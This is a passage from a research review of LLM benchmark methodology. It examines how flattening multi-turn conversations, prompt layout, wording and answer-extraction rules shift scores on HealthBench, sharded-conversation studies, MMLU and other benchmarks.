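Papers that use HealthBench are more informative, and they consistently describe the input as a conversation. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, lists the input as "Dialogue History". Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. They define a HealthBench case as a conversation that ends in a user turn, and they sampled three replies to each conversation without a system prompt, a choice they take from OpenAI's original paper. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, models receive the complete conversation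 as a single prompt and use it to answer the user's final message.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI sent whole conversations is still the replication by Flathers and colleagues, who ran it to confirm that their harness was faithful to OpenAI's reference implementation. They passed on every message and came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's score for GPT-4.1 on HealthBench Hard. In the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, 112 of the 191 turns come before the final one, so sending only the last message would have discarded a great deal. GPT-4.1 scored only 16, which had less room to fall than MDIA's 66, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Even so, such a close match would be a remarkable coincidence if OpenAI had discarded more than half of the turns.

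All of this evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns the original HealthBench. But it is consistent, and only the MDIA paper contradicts it, so the paper's claim about simple-evals is very probably false. The problem more likely originated in TietAI's own harness, since the paper calls native input "the new default" there, and an agent endpoint that takes a single question can easily lose the rest of a conversation.

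The evidence shows only that one agent able to use earlier turns scored 6.6 to 7.9 points lower on HealthBench Professional when its harness left those turns out. Its developers ran at least five versions before correcting the harness. Other teams could make the same mistake, especially if they connect an agent to a benchmark with code written for single questions. But there is no good reason to add 6 points to another team's published score.

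### What this means for MDIA's lead

The latest version in the paper, v1.0.53, scores 62.72 under the GPT-5.4 grader, 3.72 points above the 59.0 that OpenAI published for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found no description of the input format used for the 59.0, and they acknowledge that the lead could shrink or disappear depending on that format.

If ChatGPT for Clinicians received only the last message of each conversation, it would need to gain 17 points on the 115 tasks with follow-ups to close its 3.72-point gap with MDIA on the whole benchmark. MDIA gained about 36 points on those tasks under the same grader when it received the full conversation, so a product built for conversation could plausibly gain enough to overtake it. If ChatGPT for Clinicians did receive the full conversation, its score already includes that benefit and the comparison is fair in this respect.

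The second possibility is much more likely, given how other teams run HealthBench and how closely one of them reproduced OpenAI's result. Even so, it wouldn't establish that MDIA is better. The MDIA paper mistakenly describes its 3.72-point margin as within a standard error of about 2.3 points. The margin does fall within a 95% confidence interval for MDIA's score alone, which would extend about 4.5 points either way, and OpenAI published no error estimate for its system. The two evaluations may also have differed in other settings that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

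The harness matters just as much when comparing MDIA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it used for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 in OpenAI's table, while MDIA scored 50.6 with last-user flattening and 58.5 with native input. The apparent contribution of the agent's tools and instructions thus grows from 6.8 points to 14.7, though neither figure isolates that contribution, because the baseline comes from OpenAI's harness and MDIA's scores come from TietAI's.

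Cruz and Rey-Blanco have invited OpenAI to publish its product's replies so that others can grade them. The replies would probably also reveal the input format. A system given only the last messages would repeatedly guess or ask what the user meant, and this pattern would be easy to see across 115 tasks.

Another open question is how much a model loses when it gets all the text of a conversation but not the separate turns. The paper compares an agent that had the earlier text in its proper turns with one that had neither the text nor the turns. Most of the 30-point difference presumably came from the text. TietAI could test the effect of the turns itself, because its harness can also send the whole conversation as one labelled or tagged message, but the paper reports no scores for these settings.

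## If nothing the user said is left out, does one prompt score the same as a conversation?

MDIA scored lower with last-user flattening because its input lacked text it needed. A harness can avoid this loss by joining everything the user wrote into one message. In one large experiment, models scored about 24 points higher on average with these joined messages than in the conversations they came from. In other experiments the gains were smaller, and in a few the scores fell.

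### One task delivered in five ways

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) splits test questions into short messages, called shards, that together contain the same information as the original. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The question is how much profit he made. (The value rises by $120,000 to $200,000, so the profit is $70,000.) In the sharded version, the user first says that Josh has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

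| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original question in one message |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a bulleted list in one message |
| SHARDED | One shard per message, with a reply from the model after each |
| RECAP | The SHARDED conversation, then a final message that repeats every shard |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, along with all the earlier ones |

In the SHARDED condition, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Each turn, it reveals at most one shard, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it slightly. Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming. When a reply attempts an answer, the software extracts and grades it. The conversation ends once an attempt is correct or the shards run out.

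A harness could build CONCAT from a stored conversation by joining the user's messages. It couldn't build FULL, the other single-message condition, because the user never wrote the original question. The effect of flattening is therefore the difference between the CONCAT and SHARDED scores, while comparing FULL with CONCAT shows how much the rewording matters. Unlike a labelled transcript, CONCAT contains no assistant replies.

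Laban and colleagues ran 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks. With ten runs per question and condition, this came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Averaging the published scores over the models gives:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Calls to software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
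| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries of documents (13 models) | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the six tasks | 65.7 | 63.2 | 39.3 |

Merging the user's messages into one prompt raises the score by 24 points on average and by 45 on database queries. The rewording has a much smaller effect. Laban and colleagues report that the average CONCAT score was 95.1% of the FULL score, with larger losses for the smallest models.

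The paper's two headline figures, a fall from 90% to 65% and an average drop of 39%, seem to conflict, because a fall from 90 to 65 is a relative loss of only 28%. The 39% is an average of relative losses, calculated for each model and task. On summaries, for instance, a fall from 21.9 to 14.0 is only 8 points but a relative loss of 36%. The six-task means in the table fall by 26 points, or 40%, which fits both the 25-point fall and the 39% drop. The endpoints of 90 and 65 don't fit, since no model averages 90 over the six tasks. They are close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths scores, which fall from 90.2 to 64.3.

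### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues also split the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. A model's aptitude on a question is the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten runs, which represents a good run. Its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same conversation about 50 points apart.

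Suppose a model solves Josh's problem in all ten runs from a single prompt, but in only seven of ten conversations. Its mean score falls from 100 to 70, and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Its aptitude stays at 100, because aptitude is the 90th-percentile score, and on a task marked right or wrong that score is 100 as long as at least two of the ten runs succeed. The small fall in aptitude therefore partly reflects how aptitude is defined. The wide spread is still a problem for testers, because one run of a conversation is weaker evidence about a model than one run of a single-message test. Unreliability in the conversations was still about 30 points with the sampling temperature set to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness.

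The scoring rule favours the conversations. A model gets up to five attempts in a five-shard conversation, and the best one counts, but it gets only one attempt in CONCAT. A model that guesses Josh's profit correctly before it has all the facts gets full marks. The gap between the two scores would probably be even larger if the harness marked only the last reply, as HealthBench does.

Scores can fall even when a task is split across only two messages, which matters because many benchmark conversations have only one follow-up. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into anything from two to eight messages. GPT-4o's score in a bad run (the 10th percentile) fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two. These instructions were more complex than average, so scores might fall less when a simple question is split in two.

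The simulated users are also unusual. They never change their minds, reveal one fact at a time, and have always supplied everything the task requires by the end. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a replication with newer models is better evidence about current systems.

### When the system has to search

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same design to systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. One of their questions is "Who married a man who starred in Marcus Welby, M.D.?" In the sharded version, the user first asks who married someone, then says the husband starred in something, then names the series. They tested ten models on 750 questions, with seven search methods and without search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

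From FULL to SHARDED, the average F1 score fell by 5.1 points when the search query contained all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 when it contained only the latest. These losses are easy to mistake for the effect of flattening, but they include the effect of the rewording. Separating the two gives a different picture. With all the user's messages in the search query, the F1 scores were:

| Search method | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | CONCAT minus SHARDED |
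|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 | −5.2 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 | +3.4 |
| Mean of all seven methods | 43.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | −0.7 |
| No search | 23.0 | 20.5 | 19.0 | +1.5 |

On average, one merged message scored slightly lower than the conversation. The gap was 5.2 points with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 put 45.6% of the needed passages in its top five results when given the original question, but only 18.6% when given the merged shards, presumably because phrases like "I'm trying to find out" made the important names stand out less. In a conversation, the system searches again after every message, and BM25 found 35.3% over all the turns. HippoRAG first has a language model pick out the names in the query, so the rewording hardly affected it.

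If the search tool receives only the latest message, the conversations average 36.5, 1.3 points below the merged prompt. So for systems of this kind, whether conversations score higher or lower than the merged prompt can depend on what the search tool receives.

Using evidence from a conversation remained difficult even with better retrieval. When Handa and Azad compared FULL and SHARDED runs that had both found every needed passage, the SHARDED runs scored 11.6 points lower.

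Without search, seven of the ten models did better with the merged message. The strongest model, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, scored 40.5 with it and 34.8 in conversation, so newer and stronger models can still gain from flattening. But Google's Gemma-4-31B gained only 1.3 points, and the smallest Llama model scored 4 points lower with the merged message.

### When the last message needs no history

Both experiments spread one task over several messages. In many real conversations, the user instead asks a series of related questions that each make sense on their own. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such conversations. The final message is an instruction from AlpacaEval, an established single-turn test, and up to seven related exchanges come before it. The model under test writes only the last reply. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 judges whether that reply is better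 than the tested model's reply to the instruction alone.

The two inputs are native multi-turn input and last-user flattening, applied to items where last-user flattening removes nothing the model needs. If the history made no difference, each version would win half the time. For nine of the ten models, the reply written with the history won less often than that:

| Model | Wins with the history, % |
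|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 |

A win rate doesn't show how much worse a reply is, so Graf and colleagues also compared every model with a fixed set of GPT-4 replies. GPT-5 Chat beat those replies 88.5% of the time with the instruction alone and 83.5% with the history. Adding the history lowered GPT-5.2's score by only about 1 point and raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.4. So a harness that drops the history from a benchmark like this would tend to raise scores, but usually by a few points at most.

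*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) reports a much larger gap on a different kind of task. The user asks for answers of no more than five sentences and then requests something that invites a long one. GPT-4o stayed within the limit 96% of the time when the limit and the request came in the same message, but only 63% when unrelated chat separated them. The longer conversations contain distractions that the single messages lack, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a task into turns.

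### What earlier replies do to later ones

Suppose a model is told only that Josh bought a house for $80,000 and has since sold it. It could ask for the missing facts, but models often assume a selling price and calculate a profit. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop in scores in their conversations to such premature answers. Once a faulty answer is in the history, the model tends to patch it instead of starting again, and its answers grow longer with each revision. It also gives too much weight to the first and last messages, so it can miss facts from the middle. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no less affected. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

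The RECAP condition supports this explanation. Its last message repeats every shard and tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong. That message contains all the information that CONCAT provides, but the model still scores lower than with CONCAT. The obvious remaining difference is the earlier exchange.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of the model's earlier replies more directly, using 48 of Laban and colleagues' maths problems. The model saw the same user messages either with or without its own replies. Only the answer after the last message counted, so the conversations had no advantage from extra attempts.

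| Model | Own replies kept | Own replies removed | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 | 0.208 (0.063 to 0.354) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 | 0.104 (0.000 to 0.208) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 | 0.292 (0.146 to 0.438) |

GPT-4o-mini solved 12 problems only when its earlier replies were left out and 2 only when they were included. The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. Mistral-7B had kept answering that it needed more information, instead of guessing too early. When those replies were included, it often said so again after the last message, when nothing was missing.

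Removing the replies also shortens the input, so Şenol is right not to attribute the whole difference to their content. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effects of content and length in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. They replaced each earlier reply from the model Qwen3-8B with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and left everything else unchanged. The model's predictions for the next word of its answer moved closer to those it made from the original question, so the content of the replies matters, not just their length.

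In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems, of which it normally solved 90.2%. Accuracy fell to 33.0% when they planted a wrong solution as an earlier assistant message, but only to 63.1% when they gave the same wrong number as a hint in the user's text. This suggests that a mistake does less damage when it no longer looks like the model's own work. If so, full-content flattening would improve accuracy even if the transcript kept every reply. But the planted solution and the hint also differed in format, so the experiment doesn't settle this. None of the studies here compares a labelled transcript with the same conversation sent as separate messages.

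Şenol also ran dialogues of 100 turns in which the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state each time. With the full history, the models got about 60% of the first five questions right, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, average accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. However, a harness that used such a summary would make the test easier, since tracking the events was most of the task.

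### Real chats

The 350 conversations that Huang and colleagues took from chat logs are more varied than any of these simulations. They cover coding, business, creative writing and other subjects, with five to ten exchanges each. As described earlier, 36.4% of the later user turns were self-contained. One-sentence summaries of the replies often did as well as the full history, but deleting the whole history clearly hurt. The other turns were follow-ups. About half of these gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and the rest only referred to an earlier reply, as in "Reflect on your response". The earlier replies were most useful for follow-ups and made little difference to self-contained requests.

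The earlier replies could also make later ones worse. A language model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's responses and flagged 104 (14%) for carrying over something unwanted from an earlier reply. Sometimes this was a false fact or a piece of code, and sometimes GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier plan after the user had asked for something else. Of the 150 conversations, 59 had at least one such response.

Huang and colleagues replaced the replies with the same-length filler described earlier in the 96 cases from the three most common categories, and the problem disappeared every time. This was partly to be expected, because a false fact can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there, but it shows that length alone wasn't producing these errors.

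The 14% rate of unwanted carry-over helps explain why short summaries worked so well. A summary keeps the subject of a reply and discards most of the detail that could mislead the model. In one example, a user asked for a function that splits Hebrew text. When given the full history, the model reused most of a different function from the first turn. With one-sentence summaries, it wrote the requested function.

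### Replies from the dataset and replies from the model

In the sharding experiments and in Şenol's, the model under test writes all the earlier replies in the conversation, whereas HealthBench and TurnWise supply them. Flattening can have different effects in the two cases, because supplied replies don't contain the tested model's own premature guesses.

A stored reply can still mislead a model, but this seems to depend on whether it gives a wrong answer to the question at hand. The planted solutions answered the same problem the model had to solve, and Qwen3-8B's score fell by 57 points. In TurnWise, the earlier questions are related to the last one but don't share its answer. When Graf and colleagues replaced the stored GPT-4 replies with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the win rates of the six models tested changed by 2 points or less.

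Huang and colleagues tested the same chats with two kinds of history, one containing the replies from the logs and the other containing each model's own replies. Replacing the logged replies with a placeholder lowered response quality modestly. Replacing the models' own replies often left quality about the same, and it improved quality for two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

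The user's messages still came from the logs, so they may not fit replies that the model wrote itself. Those replies would then be less useful to keep, even if they were no more misleading. This possible explanation is simpler than the idea that models are harmed more by their own words than by someone else's.

A comparison between models also measures different things depending on where the earlier assistant replies come from. If each model writes its own replies, guessing too early can affect its later answers, and testers of conversational agents may want to measure that effect. Using stored replies removes it, as does flattening the conversation to the user's messages.

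Full-content flattening is unlikely to add close to 24 points on HealthBench Professional, because only 115 of its 525 items have follow-ups and the conversation histories are stored. If the stored replies are mostly sound, removing them would help little and may lose details that the user's last message depends on.

### Training can shrink the gap

If the loss comes from how models handle a conversation and not from a lack of knowledge, training should be able to reduce it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to ask for missing facts instead of guessing. They then trained each model with a copy of itself as the teacher. The teacher received all the shards in a single message, the student received them in a conversation that included its own replies, and training moved the student's answers towards the teacher's. Lin and colleagues used a related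 method in which the teacher received the original question, and they trained only the final answer, not the earlier replies.

Both methods greatly reduced the advantage of a merged message on maths problems:

| Model and training | CONCAT, before → after | SHARDED, before → after | Advantage of CONCAT, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 26.8 → 0.6 |
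| Phi-4, Chen and colleagues | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 28.2 → 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chen and colleagues | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 21.0 → −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Lin and colleagues | 87.4 → 88.4 | 65.9 → 82.5 | 21.5 → 5.9 |

A harness that merged the user's messages would miss nearly all of this improvement. Phi-4 would appear to have got slightly worse, falling from 89.4 to 88.0, even though its score in conversation rose by 21 points. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, did better with one message before training but better in conversation afterward, partly because its single-message score had fallen.

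Instructions to the model helped less. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, telling models that the conversation was likely to have several turns and missing details raised scores by about 1 point. Lin and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to wait until the information was complete, which raised its score from 65.9 to 67.0. When the prompt asked it to reset before answering, it scored 72.8, well below the 82.5 it reached with training.

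Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 mixed synthetic conversations, which raised its win rate with the history from 30.1% to 41.9%. Training on the same conversations cut down to a single turn still raised it to 40.2%, so most of the gain apparently came from extra chat data rather than practice with long conversations. The fine-tuned models also did worse on separate tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

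### Which way will the score move?

The direction depends on what the flattening removes. Dropping content that the last request needs lowers the score, while dropping the model's own wrong turns can raise it. As a rough account for any one item:

change in score = points regained by removing misleading replies − points lost with needed content ± effect of the new wording and layout

In the MDIA comparison, the second term was presumably the largest, because many follow-ups made no sense alone. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the first term was large, and the second term was zero by design because the user's messages contained everything the task required. The third term explains the BM25 result, where merging the messages produced a poor search query.

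| What the harness sends | Type of conversation | Likely shift |
|---|---|---|
| Last user message only | The last request refers to earlier turns | Down, often by a lot |
| Last user message only | The last request stands alone | Little change, or slightly up |
| All user messages, no replies | The user supplied every fact, and the model guessed early | Up, often by a lot |
| All user messages, no replies | The last request builds on a sound earlier reply | Down |
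| Everything in one labelled message | An earlier reply contains a mistake | Possibly up, but untested |

A tester can often sort items into these groups by reading them, because the stored conversation shows whether the last request depends on an earlier reply. But the tester has to run the model to find out whether it will guess early, and the result may change with the next version.

Most benchmarks mix several kinds of conversation, so the score changes from flattening can cancel out. If 40 of 100 items lose 30 points each and the other 60 gain 20 points each, the overall score stays the same.

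## How much do prompt wording, layout and answer parsing move scores?

Flattening a conversation changes its layout, and layout alone can change a score. Even when a harness keeps every word and turn, its developers still have to choose whether a colon or a line break follows the word "Answer", whether instructions are written in Markdown or JSON, how to phrase them, and what form the reply should take. These choices can change the model's answer, or lead it to give the same answer in a form that the scoring program can't read.

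### Separators, capitals and file formats

The best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. One version of a prompt might read "Passage: … || Answer: …", while another puts "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" on separate lines. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by up to 76 points between such formats.

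That maximum is an extreme case among 53 classification tasks. With 10 randomly chosen formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points and the median was 6.4. Larger models, extra worked examples and instruction training did not remove the effect, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made a coarser change. They laid out the same instructions, examples and question as plain text, Markdown, YAML or JSON (the last two are formats for structured data). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, three of OpenAI's models scored as follows:

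| Layout of the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-1106-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 |

The newest of these models, GPT-4-1106-preview, scored 7.3 points lower with JSON than with Markdown, but its scores barely differed among the three layouts other than JSON. GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, did best with JSON. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4-32k solved 76.2% with a plain-text prompt and 22.0% with JSON. He et al. read the replies and found that the model usually explained its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code, so a more lenient scorer couldn't have helped in those cases.

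In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, MMLU scores varied by 16 to 29 points for four open models. GPT-4o ranged from 78.6 with "@" to 33.0 with "?", but the question mark was an outlier, more than four standard deviations below the model's average of 69.3 (standard deviation 8.8). A harness with a conventional separator would probably avoid the largest drops. The line break worked best for Llama-3.1-8B, and adding a sentence that named the separator raised the open models' average scores.

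### Replies that the extractor can't read

None of these results shows how much of the damage occurs in the model and how much in the scoring. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured both accuracy and the share of replies that the scoring program could read. The experiment covered four open models and seven question-answering tasks, with 200 questions per task. Each question came in five wrappers, which are templates that surround the same content with different formatting and ask for a different form of reply:

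- only the final answer;
- a JSON object with a single "answer" field and no Markdown;
- lines of the form "answer: …";
- the same lines between explicit begin and end markers;
- some reasoning, followed by a final answer line.

Five runs of every combination produced 140,000 replies. Mehta padded the prompts for each task with spaces to the same number of characters, so that length would not explain the differences. Prompts with the same number of characters can still have different numbers of tokens, but the average result barely changed when the analysis included only prompts whose token counts were within 5% of each other.

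The study defines two indices for each model and task:

Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy over the five wrappers

Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) = highest share of readable replies − lowest share over the five wrappers

Averaged over the seven tasks and converted to points, they are:

| Model | FSI, with 95% interval | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 (60.7 to 87.2) | 96.9 |
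| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 (41.8 to 65.5) | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 (8.8 to 37.9) | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 (1.4 to 3.5) | 0.3 |

Phi-4 struggled mostly with JSON. It began 85.3% of its replies to the JSON prompt with a code fence, the Markdown marker for a block of code, although the prompt forbade Markdown. The extractor could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Random guessing would do far better on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so this score hardly measures what Phi-4 knows. Qwen-2.5-72B nearly always gave a readable reply, and its accuracy barely moved. It is by far the largest of the four models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

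Across all 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with the share of readable replies. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a 10-point rise in readable replies went with an 8.2-point rise in accuracy. Some of this link is arithmetic, because Mehta counts every unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed the share of readable replies. The regression shows that points were lost on unreadable replies, but not whether those replies contained correct answers. Some may have contained no answer, because Mehta cut every reply off after 24 tokens, and a model that followed the instruction to reason first would often reach that limit before the answer line.

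The choice of answer extractor can change a model's score. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right, but puts 10 of the right answers inside code fences. A strict extractor rejects the fenced answers, while a lenient one removes the fences before reading the answer.

| Replies | Number | Strict extractor | Lenient extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the requested format | 70 | 70 | 70 |
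| Correct, inside a code fence | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 100 | 70 | 80 |

If a second wrapper produces the same 100 answers without fences, the strict extractor scores that run 80. Both indices are then 10 points, even though the model answered equally well in both runs. With the lenient extractor, both indices are zero.

### Guessing what the model meant

Some extractors assign an answer to a reply they can't parse instead of marking it wrong. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, read the official scoring code of eight benchmarks that combine images with questions. Three of the programs pick the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however distant the match. Two pick an option at random, and one assumes "yes". Another uses a language model to extract the answer and, if that fails, picks the option with the closest spelling. The remaining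 program marks the reply wrong.

One of the benchmarks, MMAD, tests industrial inspection. To a question about whether a part is defective, a model replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's scorer turned this into "Yes", which happened to be correct. Hasan and Lwowski stored the replies of five open models to 1,670 questions and changed only the rule for unreadable ones. Three models always gave a clear option letter, and their scores did not change at all. The other two gained more than 20 points from the guessing rule:

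| Model | Unreadable replies | Score if marked wrong | Score with closest spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2 | 74.1 |

People checked 110 of the unreadable replies, without seeing the correct answers, to find out which score was more accurate. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of these replies, but MMAD's closest-spelling rule had marked 72% as correct. Marking them all wrong was too harsh, because 17% stated the right answer in words, such as "No." If the same share held for all the unreadable replies from both models, counting those answers would add about 5 points to Pixtral's strict score and 6 to Llama's. Both models' scores would then be much closer to their strict scores than to the ones MMAD's rule gives them.

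An extractor can also pick the wrong letter from a readable reply. A reasoning model may discuss options A and C before answering B. For one such model, every reply contained a readable letter, but accuracy differed by 9.5 points depending on whether the extractor kept the first letter or the last. Of MMAD's 13 released test programs, 11 keep the last letter and two keep the first.

### Is the sensitivity mostly an artefact of scoring?

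Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording is largely an artifact of how answers are scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates, and compared conventional scoring with a language model that judged whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's conventional scores ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

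The conventional method for these questions took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, which can differ from the one the model would write. Sclar and colleagues' main results rely on this method, so the objection applies to them. Their alternative, which checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, is just as rigid and produced even larger gaps. Nobody has shown how far the 76-point gap would shrink if a judge scored the replies. That gap also came from LLaMA-2, a much weaker model than those Hua and colleagues tested.

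A more flexible scoring program can also stabilise scores. On a mathematics benchmark where the program recognised equivalent expressions, its scores were about as stable as the judge's. Switching to a judge introduces a new prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge's sensitivity to wording then needs measuring.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found that wording had large effects even though they used a model judge. They reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 versions per problem, and tested eight open models. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a worst-case score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version, and a best-case score, which requires only one. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4 with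 the original wording, 38.2 in the worst case and 99.2 in the best.

Phi-4's worst-case score of 38.2 combines its results on the least favourable wording of each problem, so no single prompt produced it. Such a score falls quickly as the number of versions grows. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The 74.7-point gap therefore can't be compared with the spread that Sclar and colleagues report between whole runs in different formats.

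The rates for individual kinds of rewording are more useful. Adding white space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% wrong. Rewording also corrected some wrong answers, which offsets part of the loss. Language models wrote the new versions, checked that the problems' correct answers had not changed, and graded the replies. No human checked their work, so some of the newly wrong answers may be to problems that the rewording made unclear.

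The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Hua and colleagues compare average scores while Thakur and colleagues count individual answers that change. An average can stay the same while answers change in both directions. In Hua and colleagues' human check, people graded Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates, and for 14% of the questions the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Over all six benchmarks the figure was 27%, and it reached 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Better scoring removes much of the variation in average scores, but wording still affects which questions a model gets right.

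Changing the prompt can also move the average score when there is no extraction problem. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested GPT-5.4 on whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, the model scored 53.9% and answered "yes" almost every time. With a prompt that gave the rule, the clause and a plain yes-or-no question, it scored 92.9%. Its wrong answers to the standard prompt were readable, so extraction errors did not explain the low score. The standard prompt was still usable, since two Claude models scored above 87% with it.

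This comparison changed the format and removed the worked examples at the same time, and Simpson and colleagues repeated only one of the five tasks on which GPT-5.4 had done badly. They work for a company that sells a rule-based alternative to language models, but the result runs against their interest because the simpler prompt cut their product's lead over GPT-5.4 on this task from 43.5 points to 4.5.

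### Newer models

GPT-5.4's 39-point gain shows that a recent model can still be very sensitive to the prompt, but other recent models' scores have been stable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, one set out a detailed method, and one asked for a single letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0.

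These scores are so close to 100 that they had little room to move. Two much smaller models in the same experiment had more room, with scores between about 57 and 63, but neither moved by more than 1.5 points. The format may have mattered so little because all eight models reason before they write a reply, so they could work out the answer even with the single-letter prompt. Format can easily appear to matter more in small tests. On a separate set of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2 with the simplest prompt and 70.1 with the single-letter prompt, a difference that did not recur on the larger set.

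How stable a model's performance looks across prompt formats can also depend on the measure. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked models to calculate how electricity flows through a grid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right value in 37–38% of 100 cases under each of four prompt formats, but its mean absolute error ranged from 0.515 to 0.812.

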